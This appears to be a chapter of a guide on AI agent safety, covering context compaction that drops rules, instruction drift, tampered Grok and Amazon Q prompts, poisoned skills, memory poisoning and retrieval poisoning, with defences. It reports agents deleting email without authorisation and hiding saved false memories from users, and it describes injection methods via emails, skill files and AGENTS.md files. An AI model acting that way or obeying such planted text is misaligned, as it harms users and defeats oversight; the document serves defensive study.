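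Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, restaged the incident 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, software compacted it into a summary and sent the agent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

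An agent has less reason to delete anything while it is still reading, so this before-and-after comparison may overstate the effect. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by making the same request with and without compaction. Each of nine tasks had a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and a later request that would break it. Software checked what the agent tried to do. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule while the full history was in the context. After compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of attempts, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. When Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, one model broke it 60% of the time, and restoring the rule brought the rate back to zero. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations.

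Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. Agents broke the rule 28% of the time with a 15-word limit and 7% with a 300-word limit, so an application that allows 5,000 tokens for a summary may do better. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 for rules against actions that models are trained to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

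Where the operator puts a rule can matter even more. Many applications copy the system prompt unchanged into the new context and summarise only the rest. In Chen's test, violations did not rise for rules in a preserved system message, but they rose by 50 points for rules in a user's message and 45 points for rules in memory. The kitchenware shop's refund limit would probably survive compaction, but a customer's request that the assistant get their approval before ordering any replacement might not.

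### Good scores and missing rules

Compaction can remove an agent's rules without making it worse at its job. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents jobs lasting several hours. One was to rebuild a program from scratch, and its first message forbade the agent to copy the original, build a mere wrapper around it or use the internet. The prompt for writing summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

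Even so, the first summary omitted about 0.9 of the three rules on average, and the tenth about 1.9. Once a summary leaves out a rule, later summaries can't restore it. About a third of the rules remained after ten compactions, but almost none would have if each surviving rule had the same 31% chance of disappearing every time. One likely reason is that models differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

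Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted their context early and often or only once or twice. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on one of the three benchmarks. An agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading the files it has written, but those files don't record what it must not do. An operator who checked only the finished work could easily conclude that compaction was harmless.

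However, a missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. Some agents in the study cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

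Wang and colleagues found much lower survival, an average of 17%, when they inserted rules into long conversations. Those rules often had little to do with the surrounding text, and most of the models writing the summaries were small. The 81% also includes many descriptions of the product, which Wang and colleagues wouldn't count as side constraints. But even for rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, none of the methods they tested kept more than 29%. Survival depends on the model and the setting, so neither average reliably predicts the rate in another product.

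All these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may write better summaries, and the large differences in the Salle study suggest room for improvement.

### Rules that remain in the context

A model can break a rule that is still in its context. The attention drift that Yang and colleagues measured can cause this within one answer. Researchers have also studied whether a rule's influence gradually weakens over many turns. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li et al., 2024) was an early study of the problem.

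In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tried to distinguish forgetting a rule from failing to apply it. They made two copies of each conversation up to the same point, then asked the model to state the rule in one copy and gave it the next ordinary question in the other. In 88.6% of failures, the model could state the rule that it failed to apply. The average success rate across seven models barely declined, from 90.9% at the third turn to 90.0% at the twelfth. The paper lists some models with implausible version dates, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

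Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, also found that drift can level off. They asked small open models to keep rewriting a passage in three formal bullet points while a user pressed for a chattier style. At each turn they measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token differed from those of GPT-4.1, their example of a model that keeps to its goal. They then fitted a line to the changes from one turn to the next:

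change in drift = a + b × current drift

For the smallest Llama model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43. The formula predicts a rise of 7.7 at a drift of 15 and a fall of 6.6 at a drift of 25. The predicted change is zero at a drift of 29.2 / 1.43, or about 20.4.

The data show that drift didn't keep growing over eight turns better than they support Dongre and colleagues' interpretation of the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back towards a stable level. Random scatter around a constant level would by itself produce a slope of about −1, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one, and most of the fitted slopes were near −1. A stable level of drift can still be bad, and eight turns is short compared with the work of an agent like Yue's.

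Too many rules can cause failures even in a single answer. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five models produced a fully compliant short essay when the prompt contained 80 rules. Small chances of failure add up across rules, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. If failures are independent, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time will follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of answers.

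*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, found that letting models reason before answering raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 percentage points. The gains were smallest on tasks that required the model to hold back from acting, which is what Yue needed the email agent to do.

### Lower accuracy in conversation

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, report an average performance drop of 39%, but they measured accuracy, not rule-breaking. They split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The study covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations.

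When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, they did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording was not the main problem. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so length was not the main cause either. Models tended to guess the missing details, propose a solution too early and then stick to it. A model's performance in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

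Operators can't use the 39% figure to estimate how often safety rules will fail, because a model can write faulty code after a bad guess without breaking any rule. An agent that clears an inbox efficiently may also have broken its most important rule.

The accuracy problem has also shrunk somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models and found a 33% drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that raised a small Llama model's accuracy on such divided tasks from 45% to 72%.

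### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

Long conversations can also change the role a model plays. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites earlier research in which models often adopted the user's view under sustained pressure. The shop's assistant might explain the returns policy correctly at first, then gradually come to act as the customer's advocate.

The consequences can be far more serious in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI published it on 26 August, after a teenager's suicide that led to a lawsuit. In its example, a model correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards. Training put these safeguards in the model's weights, so compaction can't delete them.

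A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that parental controls would follow within a month. On 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

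That reduction doesn't show how the model behaves late in a conversation. The Decoder reports a more relevant figure from OpenAI, which said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. A failure rate of a few percent still matters when it affects people in crisis.

In 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries, which carry warning signs forward for the model to use later. They are meant to preserve what matters for safety, which a summary apparently removed in Yue's case. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others.

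### Model updates, pinned versions and regression tests

The October update shows that a model can change without any action by its users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the update as an improvement to the default model, and for people in distress it probably was. But an operator may have spent weeks adjusting a prompt to one version's behavior, and an update that is better on average can still make one of the operator's rules less effective. A product can also change models within a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison that the new routing worked message by message.

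In Chen's experiments, the model GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of attempts when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An operator that switched to a different model just for the summaries could therefore make its agent much less safe without changing the system prompt.

Operators can reduce this risk by pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a model instead of the newest one. Salle and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026. Operators also need to pin the model that writes the summaries and track changes to the software that decides when to compact. Pinning doesn't reduce drift within a conversation, and it delays improvements like the one in October. Operators will also have to change versions eventually, because providers withdraw old ones.

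Before moving, the shop can run regression tests, a fixed set of cases that check whether what used to work still does. It could replay conversations in which customers ask for refunds above £50 and see what the assistant tries to do. Yue's weeks of trials were a test of this kind, but by her account compaction happened only with her real inbox, which was much larger. A useful test has to be long enough to trigger compaction several times and should check the agent's actions as well as its words.

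The test also has to run many times. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of sessions, there is a 36% chance that 20 test sessions will all pass without a violation. With 60 sessions, that chance falls to about 5%.

### Repeating a rule or enforcing it

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule. When Wang and colleagues did so in the first message after compaction, sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13, still more than most people would accept for their own inbox. The summary remained in the context, and in at least one session it had misstated the request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional email.

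Chen got better results by having software save the exact text of the rule, about 47 tokens, and insert it after every compaction. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test. This is easy for rules the operator writes in advance, but users also add rules during a conversation. Wang and colleagues therefore used a small model to check each user message for lasting instructions and store them in a separate list. The list kept more than 90% of the rules. With the list added to the summary, a model chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of two-choice questions, compared with about 54% without it, little better than guessing.

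Reminders are less effective against other kinds of drift. In Dongre and colleagues' simulated shopping and airline conversations, two reminders of the goal reduced average drift by 6% to 12%. In their rewriting task, the larger Llama model's estimated stable level of drift rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. Laban and Hayashi had the user repeat all earlier information in every message, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65, still far below the 93 it scored when given the full instruction at the start.

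Starting a new session removes wrong guesses and old arguments from the context. The Decoder reports the researchers' advice to ask the model for a summary of all requests and start the new chat with it. But this summary can omit a rule, just as automatic compaction can. It is safer to paste in the original instructions, or at least to check the summary before using it.

All these remedies depend on the model following text. In one of Chen's tests, a fake operator message claiming to replace the stored rules raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the genuine rules as the operator's lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator's authority has to come through a channel outside the text the model reads.

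For Yue's inbox, that could have meant giving the agent permission to read email but not delete it. The agent could then have written its suggestions, and a separate program could have deleted the messages she ticked. Compaction might still have lost her instruction, but the agent would have been unable to delete any email. The restriction has to apply to the email account itself. Yue's agent was running terminal commands, so an approval button in one tool would have achieved little if the agent could reach the account another way. CaMeL applies similar controls to agents that read untrusted text.

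The approval screen should list the actual messages, because a person asked to approve "cleaning up old email" may agree to more than they intended. If approval requests are too frequent, people may start accepting them without reading. Software can enforce only rules that it can check. It can block a deletion or a £60 refund, but there is no equally simple way to stop a chatbot from gradually giving worse answers to someone in distress. Preventing that still depends on training, monitoring and tests with long conversations.

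## Grok and Amazon Q, whose prompts were altered at the source

Yue says her email agent went wrong because it lost a sound instruction. A model can also do harm by following instructions that someone has changed. In 2025, altered instructions twice led Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to post offensive material. That summer, an outsider also got a destructive instruction into a released version of Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

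### Grok's prompt in May 2025

Early on 14 May, Grok began bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its reply bot on X, saying the change made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes".

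So xAI had a review process, but at least one person could change the live prompt without going through it. A similar edit in February led to what *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) calls political censorship. In a since-deleted post that Willison (2025) reproduces in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, attributed that edit to an employee who thought it would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation.

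The company didn't say who made the May edit. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* criticises the statement as vague about the culprit and the technical details. "Unauthorized" means the change broke company rules, but it could have come from a junior employee, a senior one or somebody using a stolen account. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not said whether the same edit was the cause.

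xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code along with a record of each change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### The July update

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was posting antisemitic tropes and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that runs before the model receives a post, and unexpectedly brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

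According to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, one of the instructions that xAI blamed described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. The second instruction is probably harmless when Grok replies to most posts, but following it under an antisemitic post means writing an antisemitic reply.

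Willison found that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of Grok's published prompts. xAI's account could still be true, since the company may have retired the line before it began publishing prompts in May. But it means that for 16 hours Grok ran on instructions that readers of the public file couldn't have seen.

Another possible cause was the published prompt's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed this instruction on 8 July. Musk gave a different explanation the next day, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". All three could have contributed, because a bot told to match a post's tone is easy for users to provoke. Outsiders can't separate the causes, as that would require running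 the same version of Grok with one instruction removed at a time.

If xAI's account is right, the review it promised in May might not have caught the July change, because a code update changed which text reached the model without requiring an edit to a prompt file. A reviewer would have had to compare the complete context before and after the update to notice the difference.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

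xAI did publish prompts for a while. On 15 July it posted further edits after Grok 4, asked for its surname, searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. The model had also been looking up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, still described xAI's releases as regular and found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

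The company, by then called SpaceXAI, later stopped updating the public prompts. In September 2026 its GitHub page showed no change to the Grok prompts since 18 November 2025, although it had updated other projects that month. Grok 4.7 also came out in September, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. It seems unlikely that the company kept the same prompts for ten months and for a new model, so the files that are still public may no longer be the ones Grok uses. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI laboratory that published the system prompts of its chat products.

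Even when xAI was publishing its prompts, employees copied them to GitHub by hand. After the July incident, Willison called this "clearly not adequate for the job" and suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

The other two promises are harder to check. Grok posted antisemitic material for up to 16 hours, which suggests that the monitoring team didn't exist yet, didn't notice or couldn't act quickly. After July, xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system, but outsiders can't confirm this or tell whether employees can still bypass review. In March 2026, X investigated more racist posts by Grok. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) attributes them to users' prompts, so the case looks closer to jailbreaking than to an altered system prompt.

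### A destructive instruction in Amazon Q

The Amazon Q extension works inside Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and can run commands on the programmer's computer. The extension's source code is on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change but only AWS should be able to accept one.

AWS used its own service, CodeBuild, to build and test the Amazon Q extension automatically. According to AWS (2025), a stranger's proposed change could start a build and expose the credential that CodeBuild used to reach the source code. In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS acknowledges that this credential had too many permissions. The attacker used it to add code containing an instruction for the assistant to destroy files and cloud resources, and AWS's automated process included the code in version 1.84.0.

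HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon's AI Assistant* dates the insertion to 13 July and the release to 17 July. It also repeats the attacker's claim that Amazon gave administrator rights to an unknown account. AWS's explanation, that a credential was stolen, is more specific, and researchers had independently reported the CodeBuild weakness.

Users had installed the extension more than 950,000 times across all versions, but the number who received version 1.84.0 is not public. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist, estimated that 1.84.0 was the default for about two days.

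AWS said that no customer resources were harmed because a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the attacker said that the error was deliberate and that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater".

Quinn disputed AWS's confidence because the instruction told the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the victim's own computer, which AWS couldn't inspect. But AWS relied on reading the code, not on a lack of complaints, and code that can't run fails on every computer. Some doubt remains because The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reports that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines. The article gives no example of lost data, so AWS is probably right about the outcome, though the attacker could have written working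 code with the same access.

AWS was less convincing on disclosure. It published its first notice on 23 July, after 404 Media's article that morning. A statement in BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code compromised* describes only "an attempt to exploit a known issue". AWS acknowledged in its updated notice of 25 July that it had distributed the code. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, wanted to know when the attacker obtained the credential and what else it could reach.

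AWS replaced the credential, deleted the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Microsoft had repaired Copilot on its own servers, but installed copies of the Amazon extension kept the malicious code until users updated them.

In late August 2025 the security company Wiz reported a separate misconfiguration in the build system that let it take over one of AWS's code repositories. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes the approval step that AWS then added, which can stop an outsider's proposal from starting a build until someone approves it. AWS (2026) says it audited its other open-source projects and found that nobody else had exploited the flaw.

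### How a small edit escapes review

Suppose an employee at the kitchenware shop changes "refund up to £50" to "refund up to £500" in the system prompt. This one-character edit applies to every customer's next request. If the refund tool has no limit of its own, the edit changes the shop's payment rules just as rewriting the tool would. A change to the tool would normally go through code review and testing, but many companies let staff edit prompts in a settings page or a database.

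Even a careful reading of the edit doesn't always reveal its effect. A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does, but the effect of a line in a prompt depends on the model and on everything else in the context. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". To see the danger in the line about matching a post's tone, a reviewer would have needed to try it on hostile posts.

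In 2026 the security company CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, and found that it could change the system prompts, which were stored in a database. An intruder could have silently altered the assistant's behaviour for 43,000 users, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. There is no sign that anyone did. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) reports a fix within hours and no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data, but it doesn't mention the prompts.

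*Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends treating prompts much like code, with a record of versions and controls on who may edit them. Software teams have other safeguards that also suit prompts:

| Safeguard | How it works | Likely effect in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Software records each change, its author and its date | xAI could trace the May edit and restore the earlier text |
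| Second reviewer | The system rejects a change that only one person has approved | Blocks the May edit, if nobody can bypass the system |
| Restricted write access | Few people and programs can make changes, using credentials that soon expire | Denies the Amazon attacker the means to alter the code |
| Signed releases | The user's software checks a cryptographic signature from the publisher | Little help with Amazon Q, because AWS itself released the altered version |
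| Staged rollout | A small share of users gets the new version first | Limits how many posts the July version of Grok answers |
| Rollback | The operator can quickly return to the previous version | Shortens the 16 hours, but can't recover files that an agent has deleted |

Restricting access matters most against an outsider like the Amazon attacker, who needed a credential to change anything. The person who edited Grok's prompt in May apparently already had access, so xAI needed a required review by a second person. Testing and a staged rollout are more useful against an honest mistake like the July update, because a reviewer may share the author's mistaken belief about what the change will do.

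A signature shows who published a release and that nobody has altered it since. Checking one would have been more relevant on 29 October 2026, when a marketplace run by Cursor, another code editor, offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic employee, the copies on Anthropic's own channels were unaffected. A check against Anthropic's signature could have exposed the tampering.

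A staged rollout works only if someone is watching and, as with the shop's regression tests, there are enough answers to reveal a rare failure. Bad behaviour is easier to notice in a chatbot that posts in public than in an agent on a private computer. Thousands of people could see Grok's posts within hours, but a programmer whose files had disappeared might have blamed a faulty disk.

### Poisoned skill files in 2026

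An operator that carefully controls its own prompt can still load instructions that a stranger wrote. Many coding agents accept "skills", which are packages of written instructions that explain how to do a task. Skills often include small programs, which run with the user's permissions.

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. Pattern-matching software and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The team ran each of these in a closed environment containing fake credentials, and 762 behaved in ways that warranted review. Two researchers then examined the code and logs, and the team confirmed 157 skills as malicious, about one in 630 of the original collection. The registries removed all 157.

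Most of the 157 malicious skills followed one of two strategies. Some contained programs that stole passwords and keys. Others poisoned the prompt directly, with hostile instructions in the documentation that the agent reads. A single actor, who imitated well-known brands, produced 54.1% of the 157.

The true number was probably higher. Liu and colleagues didn't run the 94,093 skills that passed the first scan, and each test stopped after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act could have escaped detection. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later assembled 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. The two counts used different sources and methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in malicious skills.

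Checking a skill before installing it isn't enough, because malicious code can be added later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though a download doesn't mean anyone lost a password. An operator can keep the version it has reviewed and review every update as if it were a new skill. If a poisoned skill gets through, deleting it stops the agent from loading it again, but doesn't cancel stolen keys or erase false notes the agent has already saved to memory.

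An instruction file may take effect without anyone installing it. In October 2026, Forever Security reported that a file in a customer's Downloads folder had told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. The file had the name that such agents look for when they load standing instructions. The security engineer Marc David (2026) writes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran, but couldn't determine how the file had got there. In the company's tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. David advises programmers never to start an agent in a folder they don't control.

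## Instructions planted in assistants' memory

Many assistants keep notes about their users and use those notes in later conversations. Anyone who can influence the notes can affect an answer weeks later. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to influence the notes to get themselves recommended by assistants.

### Companies that asked to be remembered

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these messages also contained instructions to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

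Microsoft's security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind (the report's summary says "over 50") from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to save a whole passage of advertising in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools, including a ready-made software package and website plugins, so a company needs almost no skill to add such a button.

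The user may not have read the planted text, but it arrives in their own message, so the assistant is likely to give it more weight than a request on a web page.

Microsoft counted prompts but didn't report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the note or how often a saved note changed an answer. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. In its walk-through with an invented website, an assistant did save the note to its memories, so the method has worked at least once. But Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot.

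The count could also be too low, since the link behind a button on a web page appears in email traffic only if someone emails it. To measure the effect on answers, researchers would have to ask an assistant the same questions with and without the note and compare how often it recommends the company.

### How a saved note returns

*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory attacks, describes an assistant's memory as two operations, one after each session and one before the next. In words, *MemoryDojo* (2026) defines them like this:

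memory after session t = WRITE(memory after session t − 1, record of session t)

notes used in session t = FETCH(memory after session t − 1, user's request)

The record includes everything the assistant read during the session, such as web pages and emails. Depending on the product, WRITE may extract facts from the record, merge them with older notes, or save the full text.

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks her assistant to summarise a web page about tea, and a line on the page leads the assistant to save the harmless note "The user prefers temperatures in Fahrenheit." The note is plain text that attributes to her a preference she never expressed, and it doesn't mention the web page.

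The next day she asks about a film. FETCH finds no relevant note, and the model answers normally. Three weeks later she asks how hot the water should be for green tea. FETCH finds the note about temperatures, the software adds it to the context, and the model answers that about 175°F is best.

The note remains after she closes the first chat. Her new conversation shows the answer but no trace of the page, so she might assume that the assistant uses American units by default. If the note had named a favourite brand of kettle, she would have had even less reason to suspect anything.

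The note can also lead to a second one. The answer in Fahrenheit becomes part of that session's record, and WRITE may use that record to create another note about her supposed habit. If she later deletes the first note, the second will remain.

Some agents load their whole memory file at the start of every session instead of searching it. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, planted bad advice in such files and gave coding agents 36 programming tasks. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the programmer. OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning trace, the working notes that come before the final message. The two tools ran different models, so the difference may come from the model, the tool or both. Agents that recognised the file as an attack sometimes still wrote vulnerable code.

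### False memories sent by email

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made the Mac app send his later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but untrusted text could still create a false memory.

Two papers from July 2026 tested attackers who can only send the user a message. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter. In one of its 16 scenarios, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. EchoLeak also began with an email, but it stole data while Copilot was answering a single question.

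Across five memory systems and four models, the agents saved about 98% of the false memories and acted on about 60%. The save rate is high mainly because most of the systems store nearly everything they receive. The only two that saved less than 100% rewrite material before saving it. The tests used small or inexpensive models and versions of the systems adapted to a simulated office, so the rates may not apply to a commercial assistant.

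*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models and set a stricter standard. An attack succeeded only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply and later acted on it. Five simple handwritten methods never got a false memory saved on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team then trained a small model to write attack emails, using a copy of a typical agent for the training. When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, with no user present, these emails succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's tools and Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked for the check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

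So a well-prepared attempt may succeed against a good model even when crude ones fail. Microsoft's marketing prompts might fare differently, because they arrive as the user's message rather than in an email.

Filters that look for injected instructions are poorly suited to this problem. In the GhostWriter tests, a detector running on a ChatGPT model caught 85% of the emails that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request. A second detector caught none of either kind. An email that gives a false new address for a colleague doesn't need to contain an order, and it can look like a real notice of a changed address. Microsoft advises security teams to search for assistant links containing words such as "remember". This will find the prompts that Microsoft saw, but a company could choose other words.

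### Poisoned document collections

An operator's document store can carry false information in much the same way, but a poisoned document can mislead everyone who asks about its subject, while a poisoned memory usually affects one user.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) is the best-known early study. Its attack adds documents designed to match a chosen question and support a false answer. According to *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), the attack succeeded 90% of the time on standard question-answering tests.

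Those tests left out steps that many real systems take. A real system usually splits long documents into short passages, called chunks, before searching them. A second model, called a reranker, then reads the question alongside each promising passage and keeps the ones that answer it best. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added both steps. These are their results with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, a public set of questions and answers:

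| Attack | Success with simple search | Success with chunks and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| Joint-GCG, a later attack | 94% | 32% |
| Nie and colleagues' adapted attack | 93% | 92% |

Splitting a document into chunks breaks up the text that made it match the question. With chunks of 128 characters, the best-matching chunk of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. Nie and colleagues restored the attack by making each passage persuasive by itself. The best of the four defences they tried on GPT-4o reduced the attack's success rate on these questions only to 69%.

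The original 90% therefore overstates what PoisonedRAG would achieve against an ordinary modern system, but the low figure of 13% doesn't mean such a system is safe. *Confundo* (2026) also found that earlier attacks work only when a system doesn't process its documents first, and it warns that operators who test with those attacks may get a false sense of security. Nie and colleagues tuned their own attack on open models similar to those in the target system, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. They also used public test collections, whereas a company's own files might contain several documents that contradict the false one, or none.

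### Safeguards for memory

Copilot users can view their saved memories, delete them or turn memory off, and Microsoft says most assistants have a page for viewing saved memories. These controls help after a suspicious click, but only if the user thinks to check, and a false entry that reads like a genuine preference is easy to miss.

A report in the chat reaches the user without a search. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a line to the user's request that asked the agent to say what it had checked and done:

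| Agent and model | False memories saved: usual request | Saved: with report | Full success: usual request | Full success: with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

The rate of full success fell mostly because the agents disclosed their changes to memory. Most of the false memories remained, so the user had to read the report, notice the problem and delete the entry. The report is also reliable only if the model describes its own actions honestly, and the Claude agents still hid a fair number of the changes. A log written by the memory software would be more reliable.

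Recording where each memory came from lets software treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's own words. Torres and colleagues tested three rules for saving. In the middle one, a language model rates each candidate from 0 to 1 for usefulness, trust, type and origin, and a formula then decides:

value = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × trust

danger = type × (1 − origin)

The agent saves the candidate if its value is above 0.4 and its danger is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from a stranger scores 0.8 for danger and the agent rejects it. But contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so a stranger's false address for a colleague scores 0.08 for danger. If the address looks essential, it scores at least 0.6 for value even with no trust, and the agent saves it. This probably helps explain why at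 least 70% of the false memories got through under this rule with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

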